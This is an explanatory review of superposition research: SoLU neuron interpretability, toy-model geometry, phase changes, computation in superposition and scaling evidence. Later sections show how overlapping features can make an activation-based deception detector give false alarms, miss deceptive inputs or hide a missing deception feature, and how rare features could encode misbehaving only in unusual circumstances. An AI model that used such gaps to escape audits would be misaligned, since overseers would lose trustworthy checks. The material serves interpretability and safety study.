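In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons were interpretable with SoLU, compared with about 35% without it. With 60 neurons in each group, a gap this consistent is very unlikely to be chance. In the 64-layer model, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. SoLU was also not responsible for the whole improvement, since a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the 16-layer baseline and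 the SoLU model.

The readable neurons gave the team its first real view of what MLP layers do. Some neurons in early layers assemble tokens into words or identify a word in context. For example, three separate neurons respond to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. One neuron in the middle layers responds to numbers only when they refer to a count of people. Neurons in late layers often turn words back into tokens. One responds to "st" and makes "rag" more likely as the next token, as part of spelling out "stragglers".

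The test considered only strong activations, but a neuron that responds to one thing when strongly active may respond to many others when weakly active. The researchers later added a note saying that this had made them more pessimistic about the measure. Top examples can also suggest patterns too readily. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found coherent patterns in the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons.

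### Hidden features

The LayerNorm that restored performance may also have let the model keep using unreadable features. SoLU shrinks the activations of a feature spread over many neurons, but LayerNorm scales them back up when no stronger feature is present. The next layer can then use the feature, although someone inspecting the neurons before LayerNorm would see only tiny activations.

One researcher looked for such features by studying a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. The researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to it after LayerNorm than before. The check was informal, unblinded and limited to one neuron, but the effect was large, and the team had a similar impression of other neurons.

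Elhage and colleagues warned that the hidden features could "create a false sense that one understands all the features". That would be a serious problem for enumerative safety, because an auditor could label every neuron in a SoLU model correctly and still miss features the model needs to perform well.

The team also took the results as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition. Performance fell when SoLU suppressed features that did not align with neurons and recovered when LayerNorm let those features through, as one would expect if the network needed more features than it had neurons. But the team had originally added LayerNorm to stabilise the size of the activations and make training easier, and either benefit could account for some of the recovery.

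### Polysemanticity without a shortage of neurons

Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature, and called the result incidental polysemanticity. Before training, random weights link each feature slightly more strongly to one neuron than to the others. Noise, or a penalty that encourages sparse activations, can then strengthen that link until one neuron represents the whole feature. If the features for dogs and aeroplanes both start out most strongly linked to the same neuron, that neuron may end up representing both.

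With *m* neurons, two features have a 1/*m* chance of starting with the same neuron. *n* features form about *n*²/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is about *n*²/(2*m*). In the toy model, about half of these last, those where one feature pushes the neuron's activation up and the other pushes it down. A layer with 256 features and 4,096 neurons should therefore have about four polysemantic neurons, despite having 16 neurons for every feature. Experiments with 256 to 4,096 neurons matched this estimate closely.

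The toy model's training inputs contained only one feature at a time, so sharing a neuron never caused an error. If dogs and aeroplanes often appeared together, sharing a neuron would cause errors that training could reduce by separating them. The assumption is reasonable because most unrelated features rarely occur together in real data, but it probably makes the effect look stronger than it would be in a language model.

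Two features on opposite sides of the same neuron also satisfy the formal test for superposition, since *W*ᵀ*W* is not invertible. The test can show that features share a dimension, but not whether they had to. This matters for an audit because engineers might be able to remove accidental sharing with wider layers or a different penalty and lose nothing. But if the network needs more features than it has neurons, making every neuron monosemantic means losing some features. The drop in performance when SoLU was used alone is evidence that the network does need the extra features.

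*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) adopts superposition as a working hypothesis for polysemanticity, and considers rotated features and redundancy caused by noise in training as rival explanations. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

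## What the toy models of superposition showed

Nobody knows the true features of a trained language model, so nobody can check directly whether they overlap. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen, so they could see exactly how each network stored every feature. The experiments established that superposition occurs in trained networks, at least in small ones. They did not establish whether large language models work the same way, and much of the evidence on that question dates from 2025 and 2026.

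### The network and its data

Each input is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. A feature's number is zero with probability *S* and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The network squeezes the list into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to recover the original:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Column *i* of *W*, written *W*ᵢ, is the direction that stands for feature *i*. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of *h* with the same direction and adds a constant, the bias *b*ᵢ. ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. Training minimises the average of

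Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*.

The researchers chose this data because they thought most real features are rare, features far outnumber neurons, and some features matter more than others. A network that sorts photographs by dog breed, for instance, gains a lot from detecting floppy ears. The setup also assumes that each feature has its own direction, so the experiments cannot test whether this is true.

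### Why a linear network drops features

For comparison, the team trained the same network without the ReLU. Drawing on earlier work on linear networks, Elhage and colleagues wrote its loss roughly as

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ(*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

The left-hand sum falls as the network stores more features, because each term is zero when its feature's direction has length 1. The right-hand sum is interference, which grows as the features' directions overlap more.

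A linear network with two equally important features and a single dimension has weights *W* = [*a*, *c*]. If *r* = *a*² + *c*², its loss is 2 − 2*r* + *r*². The lowest loss is 1, at *r* = 1, and the network can reach it by storing one feature and ignoring the other. Storing both at full strength, with *W* = [1, −1], gives *r* = 2 and a loss of 2, because the interference adds more loss than storing the second feature removes. With more features, a linear network keeps the *m* most important ones and drops the rest, however rare the features are.

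ReLU makes some interference harmless. If two features point in opposite directions and only one is active, the readout for the other is negative, and ReLU turns it into zero, which is the correct value. Positive overlaps still cause errors. A negative bias can remove small errors, but it also shrinks the outputs for active features, and the trained networks lengthen their feature directions to compensate.

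Sparsity matters because superposition works best when features are active one at a time. If five features are each active 5% of the time, independently of one another, 77% of inputs contain no active feature, 20% contain exactly one, and about 2% contain two or more.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is simple enough to work out by hand. Let *p* = 1 − *S* be the chance that a feature is active, and let both features have importance 1.

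Suppose the network stores only one of them, with *W* = [1, 0]. It recovers that feature perfectly. For the other, the best it can do is output the mean every time. An active feature averages 1/2, so the overall mean is *p*/2. The square of an active feature averages 1/3, so the overall mean square is *p*/3. The expected error is the mean square minus the square of the mean:

*p*/3 − (*p*/2)² = *p*/3 − *p*²/4

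Suppose the network stores the features as opposites, with *W* = [1, −1] and no bias. The stored number is *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the outputs are ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active and *x*₁ is larger, the outputs are *x*₁ − *x*₂ and 0, so each is wrong by *x*₂. The total squared error is therefore twice the square of the smaller value.

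The smaller of two random values between 0 and 1 exceeds *t* with probability (1 − *t*)², so its probability density is 2(1 − *t*). The average of its square is

∫₀¹ *t*² · 2(1 − *t*) d*t* = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

The error is twice this, or 1/3, whenever both features are active. That happens with probability *p*², so superposition costs *p*²/3 on average.

Superposition gives a lower loss than dropping a feature when *p*²/3 is less than *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Dividing by *p* and collecting terms gives 7*p*/12 < 1/3, or *p* < 4/7. At *p* = 0.1, the loss is about 0.031 from dropping a feature and about 0.003 from superposition, a tenth as much. At *p* = 0.8, the loss from superposition is twice the loss from dropping a feature.

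The threshold depends on the setup. It is 1/2 in Shi and colleagues' version, which uses on-or-off features and compares superposition with storing one feature and outputting zero for the other. In both versions, the loss from dropping a feature shrinks roughly in proportion to *p* and the loss from superposition roughly in proportion to *p*², so superposition always gives a lower loss once features are rare enough.

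### Abrupt changes between strategies

To map when networks use superposition, the Anthropic team trained networks with two features and only one dimension to store them in. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the extra feature's importance from 0.1 to 10, and varied *p* from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. Depending on these values, the networks stored only the first feature, only the extra feature, or both in opposite directions.

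The calculation above explains the shape of this map. If the extra feature has importance *I*, dropping it gives a loss of *I*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4), and storing both features gives a loss of (1 + *I*)*p*²/6. Storing both is better when *I* is greater than 2*p*/(4 − 5*p*). This threshold is two thirds of the other feature's importance at *p* = 0.5, but only about 6% of it at *p* = 0.1.

Elhage and colleagues called this a phase change because the best weights jump from one arrangement to another when the two losses cross. They found similar boundaries for three features in two dimensions. The sharpness of the boundaries mattered to them because it suggested that any network might have conditions under which superposition disappears completely.

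In a comment published with the paper, DeepMind researcher Tom McGrath solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without a bias. He found an arrangement the team had missed, which he called the "confused feature" regime. When both features are important and often active, the network gives them nearly the same direction, with *W* close to [0.71, 0.71], and cannot distinguish them.

It occurs because blending the two features gives a lower loss than dropping one. With those weights, each output is the average of the two features, and the expected loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Dropping a feature and outputting its mean would give the same loss, but a network without a bias can only output zero for a dropped feature, which gives a loss of *p*/3.

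McGrath also found that some transitions are smooth rather than sharp phase changes, which explains a blurry region in the team's map. The switch between opposites and confused features does appear to be abrupt.

Larger networks gave similar results. With 20 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions, a ReLU network trained on dense data represented only the five most important features, as a linear network would. As the features became rarer, the network began to store the less important ones in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and eventually it put every feature in superposition. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved almost identically. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same kind of network at much larger sizes and finds that it passes from no superposition, through partial superposition, to a phase in which it represents every feature.

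### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Next, the researchers gave a network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To measure how much space each feature got, they defined its dimensionality as

*D*ᵢ = |*W*ᵢ|² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

where *Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has a dimensionality of 1. Three features in a triangle have angles of 120 degrees between them, and the cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2, so each has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

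As the team varied the sparsity, they expected a smooth spread of values. Instead the features clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular shape:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

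The network split its 30 dimensions into small blocks at right angles to one another and arranged a few features in each, so features in different blocks did not interfere. Pairs of features pointing in opposite directions were the best arrangement over a wide range of sparsity.

Some of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons on a sphere would spread out as they repel one another. When features are rare and equally important, arranging them in the network is nearly the same problem. Five electrons form a triangle around the equator with one at each pole, which would give an average dimensionality of 3/5. But the networks had no cluster at 3/5, because the triangle and the pair of poles are separate blocks. Each feature in the triangle has a dimensionality of 2/3, and each feature at the poles has 1/2.

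The dimensionalities of all the features added up to about *m* when the network packed them efficiently. Fred Zhang, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained why in another comment. When the directions are well spread out, a feature's dimensionality nearly equals its leverage score, a standard quantity in matrix theory, and leverage scores always add up to the number of dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that features must settle into such blocks if a network uses all its capacity. The proof assumes this condition based on observations of trained toy networks.

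Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry might be "too elegant to be true" outside their own setup, and later work justifies their caution. Researchers at Redwood Research studied a variant with a different activation function. According to Shi and colleagues, its features tend to form one large overlapping group instead of many small shapes. In this variant, sharing dimensions helps only if the features' kurtosis, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare large values, is higher than that of a bell curve. Rare features usually meet this condition, which makes it clearer why sparsity matters.

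Even in the original setup, the regular shapes depend on the features being equal. The team started with five features arranged in a pentagon and made one of them rarer. The others moved towards it, stretching the pentagon. When that feature became about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network stopped representing it and rearranged the other four into two pairs of opposites.

### How many features fit

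The toy network cannot use all the nearly perpendicular directions in a high-dimensional space, because each extra feature adds interference. Elhage and colleagues used a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse data from few measurements, to argue that accurate recovery requires *m* to be at least on the order of *n* · *p* · log(1/*p*). Ignoring an unknown constant, that allows about 22 features per dimension at *p* = 0.01 and about 145 at *p* = 0.001.

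The limit is very different if the number of features active at once stays fixed as the total grows. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can then store exponentially many features and still let a linear readout recover them. Shi and colleagues explain that the width required grows with nearly the square of the number of active features. A layer would therefore need to be nearly 100 times as wide to handle 100 active features as to handle 10. Nobody knows how many features are typically active in a language model, so these results do not determine how many it contains.

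### Features that occur together

In real data, some features often occur together, such as fur and ears in a photograph. The Anthropic team imitated this by making the features within certain groups always active at the same time. The networks tended to put such features at right angles, where they would not interfere. With 20 features in two groups of ten and only ten dimensions, a network gave the features within each group nearly perpendicular directions, and the two groups overlapped.

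When there was too little room to put correlated features at right angles, the networks placed them side by side. With even less room, they merged them into a single direction, much like the principal components that a linear network learns. In one experiment, a network had to represent three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions. At *p* below about 0.05, it kept all six features separate in a hexagon. As *p* rose, the pairs merged one by one, the last by about *p* = 0.25. The networks tended to store features that never occurred together in opposite directions.

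*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that interference between correlated features can be useful. If fur usually comes with ears, a readout for fur that picks up some of the signal for ears is more likely to be right. The network then needs to filter out less interference. Shi and colleagues report that correlated data can produce clusters and rings of features, which resemble structures found in language models more closely than pentagons do. This suggests that treating interference as random noise, as much of the 2022 analysis does, is too simple for language.

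### Computing with overlapping features

The networks described so far only store features and read them back. A layer of neurons in a language model also computes, and its activation function gives it a privileged basis. As a first attempt to model such a layer, the team added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that *h* = ReLU(*Wx*), and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. Every neuron was monosemantic when features were active at least half the time, and polysemantic when they were active 8% of the time or less. In between, the networks had both kinds. But the task did not require the extra ReLU, and training produced networks that avoided relying on it where possible.

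The researchers therefore set a task that required one. The network had to output the absolute value of each feature, with inputs now ranging from −1 to 1. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

A network with six neurons and three features learned exactly this. The team then trained networks with 40 neurons and 100 features, of which the obvious method could handle only 20. With dense data, each neuron served one feature. At *p* = 0.03, a few neurons became highly polysemantic and took on less important features. By *p* = 0.001, all the neurons were polysemantic. The networks were now computing the absolute values of more features than the obvious method could handle, though with some errors.

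At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and others with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations nearly all come from its main feature, while its weak activations come from a mixture of features. This matches what the same team had seen in language models when they tested SoLU, which is one of the better reasons to think the toy networks resemble real ones.

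*Toy Models of Superposition* also describes how one network limited interference between features that shared a neuron. Suppose a neuron serves features *A* and *B* with input weights of 2 and −1/2 and output weights of 1/2 and 2. If *A* = 1, the neuron's activation is 2. It correctly adds 1 to the output for *A*, but it also adds 4 to the output for *B*, which should be zero. If *B* = −1, the activation is 1/2, which correctly adds 1 to the output for *B* and only 1/4 to the output for *A*. Almost all the interference is therefore from *A* to *B*. A second neuron strongly inhibits *B*'s output whenever *A* is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

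Later theory suggests that computing in superposition is much harder than storing features. Adler and Shavit, whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied networks that combine pairs of on-or-off features into outputs that are on only if both features are. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, *m*. But a network of fixed depth and precision that can be set to compute any list of these combinations can handle only about *m*² of them, or slightly fewer. Particular lists may need much smaller networks.

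It is also uncertain how readily training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute about a network with 50 neurons that had to apply ReLU to each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues reported in 2025 that it did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, and took this as evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the setup had accidentally mixed the features together in the target, and the advantage disappeared without this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixing and trained on the usual squared error, and their network handled only half the features. When they penalised large errors more heavily, by using the fourth power of the error, the network spread its errors over all 100 features and used five to seven neurons for each.

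This dispute does not undermine the absolute-value result, because the Anthropic team traced the shared computation in the weights rather than inferring it from the loss alone. But training does not always produce computation in superposition when it is possible, and whether it does can depend on something as simple as how the loss treats large errors.

### Vulnerability to small changes in the input

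Superposition also made the toy networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which a small change to the input causes a large change in the output. Without superposition, the output for feature 1 depends only on feature 1, but superposition makes it respond slightly to many other features as well, so an attacker can change all of them slightly at once.

Elhage and colleagues calculated the most damaging change to an input, up to 10% of the average input size. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. The formula for dimensionality explains why. If all the directions have length 1, and one ignores the ReLU and the bias, the squared error from the worst attack on feature *i* is proportional to Σⱼ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)², which equals 1/*D*ᵢ, so a feature with half a dimension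 has twice the squared error of one with a whole dimension.

Training the networks to resist adversarial attacks reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the attacks were as large as 80% of the input. The researchers were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to such attacks on real models, since other theories explain them without it. Testing the link in a real network is difficult because the number of features per dimension is unknown. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tries to estimate that number with sparse autoencoders instead of counting known features.

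### What other researchers reproduced

The team invited outside researchers to comment on an early draft, and several repeated the experiments with their own code:

- **Redwood Research.** Kshitij Sachan reported that Redwood had reproduced the basic results, the phase diagrams and the main geometry plot. The phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions.
- **DeepMind.** McGrath reproduced the basic results and the phase diagrams before adding the exact solution.
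- **OpenAI.** Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing reproduced the basic results, the clustering of dimensionalities, and a finding that features jump suddenly from one dimensionality to another during training.
- **Independent and academic researchers.** Spencer Becker-Kahn reproduced some of the main graphs. Marius Hobbhahn reproduced the basic results and the experiments with a ReLU in the hidden layer.

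These replications make it very unlikely that the main results come from a bug, though they can only confirm what happens in the toy models. None of the comments specifically mentions repeating the absolute-value or adversarial experiments, so those results have less support.

### What the team expected to carry over

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over, and perhaps the link to adversarial attacks. They were much less sure about the geometry and the sudden jumps during training.

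*Toy Models of Superposition* mainly argued that its toy networks fit what people had already seen in real ones. Real layers often contain both polysemantic and monosemantic neurons, as the toy networks do. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons increases in later layers. The toy models would predict this if later layers detect rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are also extremely polysemantic. If that layer separates the meanings of ambiguous tokens, its features would be very rare too.

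This is reasonable but fairly weak evidence. The researchers knew these facts before they built the toy models, and they did not measure how rare the features were in either case. Accidental sharing of neurons could also explain some of the polysemanticity.

The assumption that features are directions has passed a more demanding test, though only in one small model of a simple game. Other researchers had trained a transformer on moves from the board game Othello and found that it kept track of the board. They could read the state of each square with a small nonlinear network but not with a linear probe, which seemed to count against the assumption. Olah argued that the model might be using different features from the ones they had looked for. Nanda reported finding such features in a comment added to Elhage and colleagues' paper. The model recorded whether a piece belonged to the player about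 to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white, and a linear probe could read this easily. Changing the model's internal representation of the board along those directions led it to play moves that were legal on the altered board.

### Superposition in real language models

The most quantitative evidence from language models concerns how their performance improves with size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a version of the toy network in which some features were more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting weight decay, a training term that shrinks the weights.

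With weak superposition, the network stored only the most common features, and its loss came from the ones it left out. How fast the loss fell as the network got wider therefore depended on how common the remaining features were. With strong superposition, the network stored every feature, and its loss came from interference. The squared overlap between two random directions in *m* dimensions averages 1/*m*, so doubling the width should halve the loss. The loss did fall at this rate for a wide range of feature frequencies, but it fell faster when a few features were far more common than the rest.

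Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the output matrix as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/*m*. The loss, minus a constant for the part that does not depend on size, fell as 1/*m* to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models implied a power of 0.88 ± 0.06.

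Some overlap between tokens is unavoidable, because a model with 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions cannot give every token a perpendicular direction. It could still shrink most tokens' rows in the output matrix to almost nothing, as a network with weak superposition does. Liu and colleagues concluded from the lengths and overlaps of the rows that the models had not done this. That is good evidence of superposition in the output matrix, but tokens are a special kind of feature. The result doesn't show how many more abstract features, such as "this statement is false", the middle layers represent.

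The fit to the loss is suggestive, but other theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/*m* under some conditions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model the processing that happens between the input and the output. Shi and colleagues point out that a stronger test would be to change the amount of interference in a language model and see whether the loss changes as predicted.

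Sparse autoencoders provide a different kind of evidence. *Representational Capacity* (2026) notes that researchers extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than it has dimensions, and calls such results direct evidence of superposition. That many directions must overlap. But researchers choose in advance how many directions a sparse autoencoder will have, so a large number does not show that the model itself uses as many. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. The stronger evidence is that some of the extracted features change a model's behaviour when researchers manipulate them.

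Some features may not correspond to a single direction. Shi and colleagues describe quantities that language models represent along curves, and concepts that take up several dimensions. Counting directions would then give the wrong number of features, even if superposition were common.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* credits the toy models with showing that superposition "definitely occurs in at least some situations". For large language models, *Understanding AI from the Inside* concluded in November 2026 that it "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". That is fair for the hypothesis as a general account of how these models store knowledge, but too cautious for the output matrix, where there are many times more tokens than dimensions and Liu and colleagues have measured the overlap. The main uncertainty is about the layers between input and output, where researchers have no independent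 list of features to count.

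## Why superposition prevents a complete list of features

Because of superposition, researchers cannot list a layer's features simply by going through its neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) goes further in its strategic section, claiming that listing a model's features and undoing its superposition are equivalent problems. The geometry behind this claim is sound, but the equivalence depends on conditions that a trained model may not meet.

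### Listing features and unfolding activations

If a layer has a privileged basis and no superposition, as seems roughly true of the early layers of InceptionV1, and its features line up with its neurons, then a list of its neurons is also a list of its features. The alignment is a separate condition because rotating the features away from the neurons doesn't create superposition.

Elhage and colleagues argued that if researchers already had the list and knew the direction of every feature, they could "unfold" the layer into a larger one without superposition. The layer's activations are *h* = *Wx*, where the columns of *W* are the known directions and *x* holds the unknown strengths of the features. With more features than neurons, infinitely many values of *x* fit the same *h*. Researchers can use compressed sensing to find the *x* with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to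 have few active features. The entries of this *x* are the activations of an imaginary larger model with one neuron per feature.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* states the classical guarantee that, for a suitable *W*, the method exactly recovers every *x* with at most *k* active features out of *n*, provided the layer has on the order of *k* log(*n*/*k*) neurons. Random directions are very likely to be suitable, but a trained network's directions might not be, and Shi and colleagues point out that someone would have to check them.

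The directions must also be the ones along which the network writes its features. These can differ from the best directions for reading them. If the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, a later layer can still read "cat" perfectly along a third direction that is perpendicular to "happy".

### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon that the toy networks learned for five rare features shows how one feature can be mistaken for another. Suppose the features are deception, weather, chess, cooking and football, in order around the pentagon, and each has a direction of length 1. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. A text about the weather that contains no deception therefore still scores 0.31 along the deception direction.

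A bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that no five directions of length 1 in a plane have a smaller total squared overlap than this arrangement.

Elhage and colleagues warned that superposition could mislead someone who looks for manipulation by comparing a new input's activations with those of known examples. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors. If every active feature has a strength of 1, the pentagon gives these results:

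| Active features | Score along the deception direction | Cosine similarity to deception |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1 | 1 |
| Weather | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Weather and football | 0.62 | 1 |
| Deception and chess | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Deception, chess and cooking | −0.62 | −1 |

In this example, an honest text about football in the rain matches the deception feature perfectly, and a deceptive text about chess scores no higher for deception than a weather report. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, most overlaps between features would be far smaller, and a single unrelated feature would rarely cause a false alarm. The errors could still add up when many features are active, so a comparison that works on typical inputs may fail on unusual ones.

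Compressed sensing corrects some of these errors. The activations for weather alone at a strength of 1 could also come from deception and chess at 1.62 each. Compressed sensing selects the option with the smaller total strength, so it correctly returns weather. But deception and chess at a strength of 1 each produce exactly the same activations as weather at 0.62, so in that case it returns weather incorrectly. No other method could distinguish these two cases using only the activations.

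The same thing happens with any two features that are not neighbours. If each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs, about 1.2% of inputs contain such a pair and unfold incorrectly. This is why Elhage and colleagues claimed only that unfolding works with high probability. That is enough for studying typical behaviour, but someone who claims that a model never deceives also has to account for the remaining inputs.

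Researchers may also be unable to tell that their list is incomplete. Suppose they know every direction except the one for deception. When deception alone is active, they can reproduce the activations perfectly as weather and football at 1.62 each, with no remaining error to suggest that a feature is missing.

The only clue that a feature is missing is that the explanation uses two features where one would be enough. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) generalises this with an analogy to dictionaries. If a dictionary leaves out a word but can still describe every situation, it must use twice as many words for at least one of them. Researchers can therefore use sparsity to find a gap in the list, but only if they have looked at an input where the missing feature matters.

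### Removing features one at a time

Without superposition, researchers could find features one at a time, even in a layer with no privileged basis. They would identify one meaningful direction, remove everything along it, and look for the next in what remained. Removing the first feature would leave the others intact because they are perpendicular to it. Elhage and colleagues compared this to the Gram–Schmidt process, a standard way of building a set of perpendicular directions.

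In the pentagon, removing the deception direction leaves a single line, and the other four features lie on it. Weather and chess point one way, with lengths of 0.95 and 0.59, and football and cooking point the other way with the same lengths. Weather at a strength of 0.62 is now indistinguishable from chess at a strength of 1. Removing one more direction leaves nothing, although the researchers have found at most two of the five features.

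A larger layer with 1,000 dimensions likewise allows at most 1,000 such removals, however many features it has. Researchers could instead try to subtract only what the deception feature contributed to each activation. But they would need to know how strongly that feature was active, and its score also includes contributions from the other features, so they would have to work out the features together.

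### What correct features leave unsolved

Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition also makes activations and weights harder to interpret. In a vision model whose neurons each respond to one feature, researchers can describe the activations for a picture of a dog's head as a floppy ear, short golden fur and a snout. They cannot do this when the neurons are polysemantic, and they also cannot read the weights as circuits, as in the example of the neuron for cars, nurses and waterfalls.

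A complete list would restore the descriptions, within the limits of compressed sensing, but it would not by itself make the weights readable. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) showed why in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* by treating the toy network as a circuit that should pass each feature on unchanged. In the pentagon, the effective weight is 0.31 from weather to deception and −0.81 from chess to deception. The circuit needs neither connection. Both exist only because the features share two dimensions, and an auditor who knew all five features perfectly would still see both weights.

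*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers expanded the model into about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and predictions. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to a next token was to "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model normally outweighed this connection.

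Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on predictions increased the loss by only 0.01 nats. But the remaining helpful connections outnumbered the original model's parameters. Some harmful connections also had large effects, so filtering by effect did not remove them all.

Olah and colleagues say this had worried the team since before *Toy Models of Superposition* came out. They think interference weights probably matter less for alignment than the connections a model relies on, but wrote that this claim "warrants serious scrutiny". Testing every connection in a large model is impractical, since ten million features form 100 trillion ordered pairs. Solving superposition in the 2022 sense therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for reading circuits.

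### Features that look separate on a narrow set of inputs

The toy networks used perpendicular directions to represent features that occur together. Elhage and colleagues called these directions a "local orthogonal basis." If real models have such bases, simple methods might work on one kind of text at a time. One such method is principal component analysis, which looks for the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most.

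Suppose that in the toy network that stored two groups of ten features in ten dimensions, the first group is active in customer-service conversations and the second in negotiations. A researcher who studies only customer service will find ten clean features that account for all the variation in the ten dimensions. The researcher will miss the ten negotiation features, even though the list looks complete. When a negotiation feature becomes active, it will look like a mixture of customer-service features.

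The researcher could then study negotiations and other kinds of text. But to be sure of finding every feature, they would need a complete list of the kinds of text the model might be given, and listing features was supposed to make such a list unnecessary. Some inputs will also mix two kinds of text, so overlapping features will be active together.

### How many features could be hidden

The upper limit on how many features fit in a toy network also comes from compressed sensing. To recover *k* active features out of *n*, a layer needs a width *m* of at least some constant times *k* log(*n*/*k*). If each feature is active with probability *p*, about *np* are active at once. Substituting *k* = *np* gives

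*m* = Ω(−*n* *p* log *p*)

where Ω means "at least a constant times". The minus sign makes the result positive, since log *p* is negative.

For a fixed *p*, the maximum number of features therefore grows only in proportion to the width. Elhage and colleagues saw this as good news for anyone hoping to eliminate superposition. But the limit rises steeply as features become rarer. With the unknown constant set to 1, and each feature active once in a million tokens, the bound allows about 72,000 features per dimension, or roughly 700 million in a layer with 10,000 dimensions. Such rare features are plausible. Elhage and colleagues noted that language models contained information about several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

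This is an upper bound, and real models may hold far fewer features. The proof assumes that the network accurately reconstructs every input with *k* active features, and that *W* roughly preserves the length of every sparse input. Toy networks often break the second assumption by dropping features. The formula also gives every feature the same *p*, though real features surely differ in how often they occur. Elhage and colleagues hoped that the steep rise was an artefact of the proof.

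The bound does show that lack of space is no reason to think a rare feature is absent. This matters because a feature for misbehaving only in unusual circumstances would be rare.

A model must compute from the text whether a statement is deceptive, so the tighter limit on computing features may be more relevant to an audit than the limit on storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, concluded that the number of parameters is a good estimate of how many features a network computes. By that estimate, a model with billions of parameters could still compute billions of features.

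### Whether superposition was the main obstacle

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn overlapping features, but their evidence about large language models was indirect. Their open questions included how realistic these toy models are and whether superposition might disappear in large enough models.

Anthropic's researchers argued that superposition was a "clear challenge" to the most promising path they saw, but they did not compare it with other obstacles. Treating it as the main obstacle was a judgement about research priorities, and a reasonable one, since researchers cannot label features or trace their connections until they can separate them.

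Scale was the other obstacle they discussed most. Elhage and colleagues described finding feature directions in a large model as a major engineering challenge. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah connected scale to superposition. In vision models, related neurons tend to be more strongly connected, so researchers can use the weights to group them. Olah hoped to organise the features of language models in the same way, but expected superposition to hide the groups.

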